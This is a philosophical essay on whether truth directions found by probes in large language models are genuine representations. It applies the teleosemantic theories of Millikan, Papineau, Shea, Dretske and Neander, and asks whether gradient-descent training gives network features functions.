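# Do features in neural networks represent? Tests based on function and downstream use

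## Why carrying information is not enough for representing

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes one thing represent another. On these theories, a state inside an animal or a machine is about something, such as a nearby predator, because the state has a certain function. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates the approach to the mid-1980s and to the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. Most attempts at a scientific account of meaning relied instead on correlations between inner states and the world. Millikan and Papineau had people and animals in mind, but the same question now comes up about large language models, because researchers routinely claim that these models "represent" things and often base the claim on correlations.

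A typical case concerns truth. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and two colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart using only activations from the middle of the computation. The probe was right about 94% of the test statements. From this result, Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, conclude that "the model is determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle processing steps, even in some cases where it then gives a wrong answer.

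Newer probes do at least as well. *Social Priors* (2026) describes one fitted to Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, on statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and the negations of both. It scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements in 15 models. A score of 1.00 means the probe ranked every true statement above every false one, and guessing would give 0.5.

Something in these models correlates very closely with truth, but it doesn't follow that the models represent truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, identifies the step from "the activations predict it" to "the model represents it" as a standard habit of the field, but that step leaves several questions unanswered.

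### Information is cheap

One thing carries information about another when the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing the first helps in guessing the second. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", gives the example of heart rate, which rises with excitement. If carrying information were enough for representing, heart rate would represent excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Causes would also represent their effects, because statistical dependence is symmetric.

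Saying that a language model's internal state carries information about a target seems to add nothing. Garg cites the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory by which no internal state of a network can carry more information about a target than the input did. Given how the world is, the text of a plain factual statement determines whether it is true. The text "Paris is in Japan" therefore carries as much information about its own truth as any layer of a model could, but nobody would say that the text represents itself as false.

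A network can change the format of the information it carries. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but in a tangled form that the brain has to process further. A simple probe can pick up only what a weighted sum of the activations would reveal, so when it succeeds, it shows that the information is in a form that other parts of the network could easily read. But it doesn't show that any part does read it, and decodable information can be present in a system without affecting anything.

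It can also be unclear which information a probe has found. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The activity of such a neuron correlates with edges in the image, with boundaries between objects and with surface texture, so correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the neuron represents. Similarly, people believe true statements and write them down, and a model trained on that writing assigns them high probability. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may therefore be detecting what people believe or what the model finds likely, rather than truth.

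Early truth probes had this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they failed on negated sentences, which led Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark to suspect that the probes had found "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". Training on negated sentences as well seems to fix this particular error. The probe in *Social Priors* separates true from false perfectly among affirmative statements and also among negated ones.

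Other confusions are harder to remove. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied four models answering questions and separated an answer's correctness from the probability the model gives it, two things that usually go together. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to prefer the more probable one, still picked out correct answers on new questions. Probes trained on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, where the model always favoured the wrong one, did worse than a baseline that used only the answers' average log-probability. A direction that seems to track correctness may therefore be closer to tracking what the model would say. The experiments used answers to questions, not bare statements, so they don't settle what Bürger's probe found, but they show that high accuracy can't settle it either.

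### Error and the disjunction problem

Even if someone found the one property with which a state correlates best, the correlation alone would not make it possible for the state to be wrong. Smoke means fire, in the sense of carrying information about it, only if there is a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts Colleen's spots, which mean measles only if she has measles, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which keeps its meaning when she is well. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws the same distinction between information, which is always true, and a representation, which may not be.

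Statistical information is looser than this, since an imperfect correlation means the state and the property sometimes occur without each other. But these exceptions are noise, which is different from error. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual scene. The wearer reaches left for an object that is on the right, and the natural explanation is that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet the visual states carry as much information about the scene as they would without the glasses, so the amount of information gives no reason to call them mistaken.

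The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates it with a deliberately crude theory: a mental state represents cats if and only if the presence of a cat is always what causes it. If Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat, she has made a mistake. But under the crude theory, her mental state doesn't mean "cat", because a fox has also caused it. At best it means "cat or small fox", which makes Joan right. The same happens with any other apparent error, because whatever causes the state becomes part of what it represents.

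An obvious fix is to count only what causes the state in good viewing conditions, when Joan wouldn't confuse the two animals. This rules out the fox but not the pattern on her retina. Even in perfect light, the cat causes the state through that pattern, and the pattern does so just as reliably. The fix therefore doesn't explain why the state means the cat rather than the pattern. A critic can also ask why the state doesn't mean "cat in good light".

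The same problem arises for truth directions. Suppose the one in Llama-3-8B responded strongly to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false but widely believed. One researcher might say that the model misrepresented the statement as true. Another might say that the direction stands for "true or widely believed" rather than "true", and so responded correctly. The activations and the 94% result are consistent with both interpretations. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* against the broader claim that large models converge on a shared picture of reality because their activations come to resemble one another. They argue that resemblance between two models doesn't determine what a state in either of them represents.

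*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the condition that a representation must be capable of error, arguing that representing and misrepresenting alone don't explain why a system succeeds or fails. It still sets conditions on a state's role and on behaviour, so a probe score wouldn't be enough on that account either.

### Function as the standard of correctness

Teleosemantics deals with the disjunction problem by appealing to function, because a function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why the gland counts as defective. Most teleosemantic theories define a thing's function historically, as what earlier things of its kind did that led to their selection. If Joan's state has the function of occurring when a cat is there, then the state is in error whenever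 a fox triggers it, no matter how often that happens.

In the consumer-based form of the theory, the function lies in how something else uses the state. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkey that calls is the producer and the monkeys that react are the consumers. One call makes them look up, which is the right response if an eagle is nearby, so that call means "eagle". In general, if a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, whose purpose is to achieve some end E, then R represents the condition C that must hold for B to achieve E. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual and motor systems.

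Papineau then imagines nervous monkeys who mostly give their eagle call in response to clouds and aeroplanes. The call would correlate better with clouds than with eagles. It would still mean "eagle", because looking up brings a benefit only when an eagle is there. On this theory, then, a state can represent something that is usually absent when the state occurs, which a correlation could not show.

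Papineau holds that the consumer's behaviour alone determines content. Millikan, from whom he takes the terms "producer" and "consumer", gives the producer a role too. Her conditions also differ from those of Nicholas Shea, the other main theorist of function here. All three would want to know more about a truth direction than how well a probe reads it. On a consumer-based view, the direction represents only if some later part of the model takes it as input and relies on it to do its own job.

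### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann mention a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models above. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer typically does this to the vector x at a given position:

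x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step has several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. If "baseball" came earlier, attention can remove the animal sense from the vector for "bat". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small ordinary neural network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

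Within one pass through the model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. Truth probes usually work on the last token of a statement, as those in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) do with the residual stream, because no earlier position has had access to the whole statement. The direction of flow also means that any consumer relying on a direction in the residual stream at layer 12 must be a head or an MLP further up, at the same token or a later one, or the unembedding.

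Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the heads and MLPs compute. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the next-token loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions and good responses, and then on human ratings of its answers or on rewards.

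The next-token loss has no term for truth, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that models may still track truth, because doing so could help them predict text. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and people still track the truth in some domains, some of the time.

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers treat as one unit. They use features rather than single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One way to get a feature is to train a probe, which requires the researcher to choose a property beforehand and supply labelled examples. For example, a linear probe for truth computes w·x + b from an activation vector x and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. The vector w gives the truth direction.

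A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers or another model then name each direction, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. The name is therefore also based on a correlation. We have no more reason to think that a feature labeled "false statement" represents falsehood than that a direction found by a probe does.

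### What "representation" means here

In machine learning, people often call any activation vector a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes this thin use from an explanatory one, in which it makes sense to say that a system would have failed at its task if it hadn't represented a certain property. The thin use is harmless, and Landau and Keren defend it as good engineering vocabulary. In the thin sense, Llama-3-8B has representations of every sentence it processes, and no experiment could show otherwise.

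Harding's own example shows why researchers also need the stronger sense. BERT, an older language model, is used to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." Someone suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. Whether or not this is correct, it makes sense only if some state in BERT can represent a word's part of speech and can also misrepresent it. Harding then turns this stronger notion into tests that researchers can run on a network. Claims that a model represents the truth of a statement also rely on this notion.

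Showing that a feature represents truth, even in the stronger sense, would not settle whether the model understands anything or is conscious. Harding writes about components that represent properties of an input and makes no claim about what a whole model thinks. Papineau holds that states that aren't conscious can represent in the fullest sense. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that teleological theories don't usually try to explain how anyone grasps or understands a meaning, or is conscious of it.

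Carrying information is not enough for belief either. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model. A state that represented truth only for statements about cities would do badly on uniformity.

Belief depends on content much more than the reverse. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true when the day is sunny and false when it isn't, and a state with no content can't be true or false. So if a truth direction turned out to have no content, it could hardly hold the model's beliefs. The model might still have beliefs on some accounts, since decision theorists reconstruct a person's beliefs from preferences without looking for an inner state that holds them. Herrmann and Levinstein grant this, but they look inside the model because its behaviour provides much less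 evidence than a person's does, and its activations can be inspected.

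## How Millikan and Shea fix what a state represents

Whether a truth direction has content depends on what gives any state its content. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea both think a state's content depends on what states of that kind have helped a system do in the past. Millikan also requires that a consumer has relied on those states, while Shea thinks it is enough if they explain how the system as a whole succeeds. Both take most of their examples from animals, whose signals and senses are easier to understand than the internal states of a language model.

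### Proper functions and Normal explanations

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) explains "proper function" roughly as what things of a type have been doing that accounts for their continued reproduction. For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping is the heart's proper function because it kept earlier animals alive long enough to have offspring with hearts, while the noise made no difference.

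Reproduction here covers more than genetic inheritance. Speakers copy words and sentence patterns from one another, and they keep doing so because the words affect hearers as the speakers want often enough. Hearers keep responding in the expected way because they benefit often enough. So a word can have a proper function, just as a heart can. A new item that isn't a copy of anything can't have a proper function in this direct way, but it may get one from the mechanism that made it.

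A thing can have a function that it fails to perform most of the time. The eyeblink reflex closes the eye whenever something comes too near, and most of these blinks keep nothing out. Keeping things out of the eye is still the reflex's function, because the few useful blinks explain why the reflex spread.

Millikan's next notion is the Normal explanation, which describes how things performed their function on the occasions that mattered for selection. The capital letter marks a technical sense in which something Normal may be very rare. For example, sperm cells Normally meet an ovum, although very few of them do.

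These explanations can be more or less detailed, as Artiga illustrates with the heart in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. The least detailed explanation of how hearts circulated blood includes an oxygen supply, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A fuller one adds where the impulses came from, and a complete one would have to include that gravity stayed constant. Millikan uses the least detailed explanation to fix content, because otherwise every state in every animal would partly be about gravity.

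### Producers, consumers and the rule between them

Artiga sets out the core of Millikan's theory, as she first presented it in 1984, in a few definitions. A state R represents a state of affairs S if R passes from a producer to a consumer and two conditions hold:

1. The producer has the function of helping the consumer by making R when S obtains.
2. The consumer has the function of bringing about some effect, and the least detailed Normal explanation of how it did so mentions S.

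In a simple example, a beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hide. The producer is the mechanism in the first beaver that makes the splash, and the consumers are the mechanisms in the others that respond to it. Hiding takes time and energy, so it benefited earlier beavers only when there was danger. Any explanation of why beavers still respond this way has to mention the danger, so the splash means that danger is near. If a beaver slaps the water because of a drifting log, the splash still means that danger is near, but it is false.

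In Millikan's account, the producer and the consumer have adapted to each other. Slapping the water would have been useless if no beaver had reacted, and reacting would have been useless if beavers had slapped at random.

Most signals also belong to a family, in which different signals stand for different conditions according to a rule. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance in the hive, and the bees that watch it fly off to look for the nectar. If the dance points θ degrees away from the vertical and the bee waggles for a time t, the rule is

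(θ, t) → nectar at θ degrees from the direction of the sun, at distance d(t),

where d(t) grows with t. Two seconds of waggling straight up might stand for nectar 400 metres away towards the sun. The rule gives content even to dances that no bee has performed before. Suppose that no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees. Such a dance would still send the others off at 42.5 degrees to the sun, and it would be wrong if they found nothing there.

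The rule also keeps background conditions out of the content. Bergman (2021) points out in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that animals need oxygen and reasonable health whichever signal in a family they are using. A signal can represent only conditions that differ from one signal to the next. A truth direction would have a very short rule, with activations on one side standing for "true" and those on the other side for "false".

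### Describing and directing at once

Millikan distinguishes directive representations, which guide a consumer to bring something about, from descriptive ones, which have to match how things are. She illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopping list and an inventory can contain the same words. If the shopper's bag doesn't match the shopping list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the inventory, the mistake is in the inventory. A desire is directive, while a belief that there is an umbrella in the closet is descriptive, because it can help someone stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

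Simple signals can both describe a situation and direct a response to it. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks. Millikan translates its directive content as "come here now and eat!" and its descriptive content as "here's food now". She calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The call presumably leads the chicks straight to action, without their first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and working out what to do. Millikan therefore regards these signals as more primitive than beliefs or desires, which are useless to an animal until it can combine them.

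Artiga objects that this idea applies to too many representations. By definition, every representation has a consumer with the function of producing some effect. If that is enough to make a representation a command to produce the effect, then every representation is a command as well as a description. Even a belief about an umbrella would be a command, and bee dances and hens' calls would not be special.

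The distinction is useful for features in a network, even if it is hard to draw. A truth direction that led straight to the output "true" could mean "this statement is true", "output 'true'", or both. A truth direction that many later parts of a model used for different purposes would be closer to a plain description.

### Shea's task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, keeps the appeal to function but changes much of the rest. He wants a theory of the representations that psychologists and neuroscientists find in brains, and he sets aside conscious states and ordinary beliefs. He tests the theory by asking whether content helps to explain behaviour. For example, a rat will find food if it correctly represents its own location and the food's, and will probably fail if it gets either wrong.

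A rifle fails this test. The trigger moves the firing pin, the pin sets off the primer, and the primer ignites the charge. This account explains the shot just as well as one that describes the pin as representing that a finger has pulled the trigger.

Content has to explain how a system achieves certain outcomes, which Shea calls task functions. One requirement is that the outcome be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Shea's example is a squirrel that crawls along a thin branch in the wind, slips, recovers and gets past a squirrel-proof collar to reach a bird feeder. A ball that shook constantly would also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this wouldn't be a task function, because its shaking doesn't depend on any input.

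The outcome must also have been "stabilised", which means that producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. Three processes can do this:

- Natural selection, as with the honeybee's search for nectar.
- Learning from feedback, as when a person keeps pressing a key that has earned them points.
- Contribution to an organism's survival. An *E. coli* bacterium changes direction at random when it meets a rising concentration of a harmful chemical. Doing so has kept that particular bacterium alive, which is one reason why it is still there to do it again.

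The three usually occur together, as they do for a bird that finds the food it has hidden. But one can occur without the others. A rat, for example, may learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, although this does nothing for its survival or its offspring. Shea accepts that pressing the lever has become a task function, though not a typical one.

Shea gives a list because a general formula would count too many effects as functions. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Critics gave the counterexample of a leaking gas hose that poisons everyone who comes to mend it. The leak continues because it poisons them, so Wright's definition wrongly makes poisoning people its function.

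Deliberate design can also give a system task functions. Engineers could build a robot that seeks out a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up, even though no process of selection or learning would have favoured that. Shea counts the explosion as a task function but sets such cases aside, because they depend on the designers' intentions and so can't explain where content originally comes from.

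All three stabilising processes depend on a system's past, but that past can be recent. Philosophers often test these theories on "swampman", an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. He has no evolutionary history, so on standard teleosemantics nothing in his head represents anything, even if he gets around well. Shea agrees that swampman's states have no content at first, because nothing he does at that moment counts as success or failure. But he will soon begin to learn and keep himself alive, and will then have task functions.

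### Correlations that explain success

To achieve an outcome robustly, a system can use internal states that stand in a useful relation to the world. Shea discusses two such relations, correlation and structural correspondence. Correlation is the same statistical dependence that links heart rate with excitement. Shea writes it as

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb),

where Fa means that item a is in state F, and Gb that item b is in state G.

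A system can exploit a correlation only if the correlation holds for a single reason throughout the region in which the system learns and acts. Suppose that a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of dangerous bacteria, and that someone who has fallen ill from such meat starts to avoid leaves of the same colour. The leaves contain a toxin, so avoiding them is wise, but only by luck, because whatever connects the colour with danger in meat has nothing to do with leaves.

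Within such a region, the correlation can be weak. Papineau's nervous monkeys mostly gave their eagle call in response to clouds and aeroplanes. Suppose there is an eagle overhead 1% of the time in general but 10% of the time when a monkey calls. Nine out of ten calls are then false alarms, but an eagle is ten times more likely than usual when a monkey calls. Responding to the calls could still be well worthwhile, because being eaten is much worse than looking up unnecessarily.

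In structural correspondence, relations among internal states match relations among things in the world, as distances between dots on a map match distances between towns. Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain where different cells become active when the rat is in different places. If the relations among the cells match the layout of the places, the rat can use them as a map. The match gives the cells content only if it plays a part in the rat's behaviour.

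Any state correlates with many things, so the theory needs a way to pick out the one it represents. Shea illustrates this with an imaginary machine that must reach a power source on a line. One component, r, tracks the machine's position, and another, t, stores the location of the source. A third computes δ = t − r, and a fourth turns δ into a speed, so the machine slows as it approaches the source and stops when δ is zero.

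With the machine at position 3 and the source at 10, δ is 7 and the machine moves forward. If a fault makes r read 2 too high throughout, δ reaches zero when the machine is at 8, so it stops 2 short of the source. The misrepresentation of its position explains why the machine misses the source and by how much.

Now suppose a lamp at one end of the workbench makes the light fade steadily along the line, so that r correlates with brightness as well as position. The correlation with position explains the machine's success directly, while the correlation with brightness explains it only because brightness correlates with position. Shea calls the direct kind of correlation unmediated explanatory information, and on his theory a component represents the condition about which it carries such information.

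He adds a practical test. If random noise disturbs r, the machine will sometimes miss the source. Making r a better guide to position should then improve the machine's performance more than making r a better guide to brightness, because the light is an imperfect sign of the machine's position. The test is fallible, but anyone who can change the strength of a correlation and measure success can try it.

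### Why Shea does without a consumer

The consumers of a bee's dance are easy to identify because they are other bees. Consumers inside a single brain are harder to identify, because an animal's behaviour usually depends on several representations together, and often no single part of the brain takes them all in and produces the behaviour.

A defender of consumer-based theories could reply that each stage of processing consumes the output of the stage before, but most stages produce further representations instead of behaviour. If a stage succeeds only when its output is correct, explaining the content of its input requires the content of its output, and the explanation may be circular. Brain areas also connect forwards, backwards and sideways, so it is often unclear where one stage ends and the next begins. Shea doesn't think these problems refute consumer-based theories, but he counts it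 as an advantage of his own theory that it doesn't need consumers.

Transformers raise the same difficulty. An attention head that reads a truth direction only adds another vector to the residual stream. To apply Millikan's theory, we would have to identify the head's function without assuming that this vector represents something. Transformers are easier to analyze than brains in one respect, because information flows only forward within a single pass.

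Shea's theory drops the consumer but still requires that a state be used, because a state that no later processing relies on can't help to explain why a system succeeds. So if a probe can read a truth direction but the model doesn't use it, the direction has no content on either Shea's theory or Millikan's.

### States recruited by learning

Networks acquire nearly everything they do through training, whereas bees don't learn how to interpret a dance. In 1988, the philosopher Fred Dretske published a theory of content based on learning. In Shea's version of his example, an animal sees a light that comes on when there is a peanut on its right. It reaches to the right, gets the peanut and gradually forms the habit of reaching right whenever the light comes on.

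Before the learning, a state inside the animal already indicated the light, and therefore the peanut. The learning connected that state to the reaching movement, and did so because of the peanut. On Dretske's theory, the state now represents that there is a peanut on the right. This content explains why the animal's nervous system has the connection. Dretske distinguishes this from explaining what triggers a particular movement. If an experimenter later turns on the light without providing a peanut, the state misrepresents.

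For Dretske, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, at least under the local circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor doubted that states meet this standard often enough during learning. A feature in a neural network is unlikely to meet it at any time.

Millikan argues that a mechanism can't have the function of producing states that carry information, even if carrying information requires only an imperfect correlation. A correlation holds across many cases, and one person's visual system can't have the function of making sure that everyone else's also responds to red only when there is something red. Mechanisms that work properly do produce states that correlate with the world, but for Millikan the correlation is a by-product, like the noise of the heart.

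Shea agrees with Dretske that correlation is important, but his theory is less restrictive in ways that suit neural networks. It covers other kinds of learning besides conditioning by reward, and it allows many states to produce behaviour together. It also doesn't require a state to correlate with something before learning puts it to use. Shea mentions artificial neural networks as a case in which the correlation and the use develop together during training.

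### What the frog represents

When a small dark thing moves across a frog's field of vision, a state R occurs in the frog, and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the wild the thing is often a fly, but R also occurs if it is a pellet from a BB gun. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether R represents a small dark moving thing, a fly, or food.

Evolutionary history alone doesn't determine whether the frog's state represents small dark moving things, flies or food. Bergman explains that earlier frogs tracked small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracked flies in order to track food. All three are therefore part of the explanation of why the mechanism spread.

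Karen Neander holds that the frog's state represents a small dark moving thing. Her theory bases content on the system that produces the state. A frog that snaps at a pellet is not malfunctioning, because its visual system has responded exactly as selection shaped it to. She therefore finds it odd to say that the frog has made a mistake. People do make mistakes without malfunctioning, but Neander attributes this to learning and inference, since a person can reason well and still reach a false conclusion, whereas the frog's reaction is presumably hard-wired.

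Millikan's theory starts from the consumer, here the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Shooting out the tongue helped earlier frogs only when they caught something nourishing, and the darkness of what they caught made no difference to this mechanism. R therefore represents food, and the frog misrepresents every pellet as food.

Shea reaches a similar answer using correlations. R correlates with small dark things, but this explains the frog's success only if we add that small dark things are often nutritious. R's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the success directly, so on his account R represents nutritious flying objects.

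The choice affects how many errors we count. If a laboratory frog snaps at ten pellets, Neander's theory implies that R was correct ten times and Millikan's that it was wrong ten times, even though Neander and Millikan could agree on every fact about the frog's brain and behaviour. Bergman describes the trade-off in terms borrowed from the philosopher Manolo Martínez. R is true more often if it represents small dark things, but a true R is worth more to the frog if it represents food.

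### Contents that are too specific or not specific enough

Both answers are hard to defend. If R represents the small dark thing that triggers it, a critic can ask why it doesn't represent the pattern of light on the frog's retina, which triggers it more directly. The same question arose about Joan's cat. Neander has tried to rule out the retinal pattern, but Bergman cites several philosophers who think she hasn't succeeded.

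Consumer-based theories tend to err in the opposite direction. Neander's example against Millikan is the male hoverfly, which chases passing females. A chase contributed to later generations only if the female was fertile, survived long enough to lay eggs and had fertile offspring. If content includes everything that past success depended on, a hoverfly misrepresents a female if it chases her just before a bat eats her. That seems far too much content to attribute to a hoverfly.

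Millikan replied that a representation can only be about something its producer can detect, and that hoverflies can't detect the future. Martínez answered that producers generally can detect these very specific conditions, in the relevant sense of "detect".

Papineau tries to limit the content to what a consumer achieves by itself. The frog's tongue mechanism catches flying insects, and other systems digest them, so R represents a flying insect. Bergman objects that the frog has no separate system for making sure that the insects aren't poisonous. If catching insects is the tongue mechanism's own job, catching non-poisonous ones seems to be its job too, and the content again starts to include more conditions.

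Dretske had discussed this problem using the example of bacteria. Some bacteria that can't live in oxygen contain tiny magnets, which align them with the Earth's magnetic field and so lead them down into oxygen-free mud. The magnets' function could be to indicate magnetic north or to indicate oxygen-free mud, and nothing in the bacterium determines which.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting something can represent it determinately. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzz, their smell and any number of other signs, then its internal state R couldn't stand for any one sign or any fixed list of signs, because the list could always grow. Barry Loewer pointed out that the list stops growing when the animal dies. The proposal also seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate senses, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition on having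 content at all.

Bergman accepts that the frog's state has no single precise content. He compares it to the vague word "bald", which has no exact boundary but still means something and clearly applies to some people. He also argues that the long disagreement among philosophers is evidence for his view. They disagree about what the right answer for the frog is, as well as how to get it, and the best explanation may be that there is no right answer.

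The argument from disagreement is not conclusive, since philosophers may simply want different things from a theory of content. But the comparison with vagueness shows that indeterminacy leaves only some cases open, such as the pellet. R is correct on all three readings if it occurs when a fly is there, and incorrect on all three if an electrode triggers it when nothing is there.

Shea also accepts a little indeterminacy. His machine's component t could represent the location of a power source or of a place worth reaching, and he sees no need to choose, because the two always coincide for the machine. Bergman adds that states used in inference, such as beliefs, can have determinate contents even if a frog's R can't.

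How far truth directions share the frog's problem depends on how a network's later layers use them. In a network, the vehicle (the thing that has the content) would be a pattern of activations. One would look for a producer in the earlier layers and a consumer in the later ones. The theories differ in what they require of each.

| Theory | Vehicle | Producer | Consumer | History | Standard of error |
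| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Millikan | A state in a family that maps onto conditions by a rule | A mechanism with the function of making the state when its condition holds | A mechanism that takes the state as input and relies on it to do its own job | Selection that adapted producer and consumer to each other | The condition behind the consumer's past successes is absent |
| Neander | A state that a detector produces | A detector with the function of responding to a certain feature | Not needed to fix content | Selection of the detector for responding to that feature | The feature is absent |
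| Dretske (1988) | A state that indicated a condition and came to drive behaviour | Whatever makes the state indicate the condition | No separate mechanism, but a learned link to behaviour | Learning by reward, which formed the link because of what the state indicated | The state occurs without the condition |
| Shea | One of several states that together carry out a task | No separate mechanism, but some states must depend on input | No separate mechanism, but later processing must use the state | Selection or learning from feedback that stabilised a robust outcome | The condition whose relation to the state directly explains success is absent |

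## Whether training gives features a function

On both Millikan's and Shea's theories, a truth direction can have content only if something in the model's past gave it a function. A language model has no ancestors, as bees and frogs do, so training is the obvious candidate. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can give features functions, and that the resulting content can be about the world outside language. Some of their critics accept that training selects features but deny that it connects them to the world in the right way. But whether training selects features at all is less obvious than this dispute suggests.

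### Selection without a population

Natural selection, as biologists usually describe it, needs many individuals that differ from one another and leave different numbers of offspring. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a network, works on a single set of weights, the parameters that determine how strongly one part of the network affects the next. For each weight w, it calculates how the loss L would change if w were slightly larger, and then moves w in the direction that lowers the loss:

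new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The update replaces the old value of w, and no competing version of the network exists.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, still regard training as a form of artificial selection, because weights that reduce error are more likely to survive it. The crucial difference from evolution, in their view, is that mutations are random while training steps are chosen to lower the loss. They think this doesn't matter, since both processes give us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right, because a breeder who could choose the mutations would still be breeding for something. But training also lacks competing variants, which looks like a more serious difference than the lack of randomness.

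*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes training in a way that makes the gap look smaller. Its example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that scores loan applicants and learns by making small changes to its weights and checking whether they would have lowered its error. A process that really tried such changes one by one, and kept the successful ones, would have variants, even if each lasted only a moment. Gradient descent gets the same answer by calculation, without building the variants.

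Theories of function differ on whether a calculated comparison is enough to give a feature a function. Millikan's proper functions require reproduction, and a training step slightly changes a weight rather than copying it. A feature that forms during a single training run therefore can't have a direct proper function. It might have a derived one, inherited from gradient descent, which engineers have copied from project to project because it produces networks that do their tasks well.

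The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a more general theory, in which things can acquire functions without reproducing if some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do. In one of his examples, the developing brain keeps some synapses and loses others depending on their activity. Garson requires a population to rule out counterexamples like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but resisting the waves isn't their function. Garson's explanation is that the rocks aren't a population, because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting.

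The connections inside a network affect whether others are strengthened, because they all contribute to the same output. Once one connection has removed an error, the gradient that would have strengthened another disappears. Garson's theory therefore seems to apply, although a feature in a network usually changes gradually, while a synapse either survives or doesn't. Shea's theory applies more easily because it requires only an outcome that feedback has stabilised, not offspring or a population. Training uses the loss to change the network after every batch of examples, which is feedback in a straightforward sense.

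### How a feature and its reader form together

A network with only two weights is enough to show what this kind of selection explains. Suppose the input x is either +1 or −1. The first weight turns it into a feature, f = ux, and the second weight reads the feature to give an output, vf. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target t, which is also +1 or −1. If x and t agree in 80% of the training examples, their product averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the average changes to the two weights are:

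change in u = η × v × (0.6 − uv)

change in v = η × u × (0.6 − uv)

Starting from small positive values, both weights grow until uv reaches 0.6, which gives the lowest possible loss. If x and t had agreed only half the time, 0 would replace 0.6 in both equations, and uv would shrink towards zero. So to explain why the network has this feature and why its output depends on it, we have to mention the correlation between x and t. For the same reason, Dretske has to mention the peanut to explain why his animal reaches to the right.

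The equations also contain something like Millikan's requirement that producer and consumer adapt to each other. The change in u depends on v, so u does not change when v is zero. Language models are much more complicated, but their gradients also reach a feature only through the later parts of the network that the feature affects.

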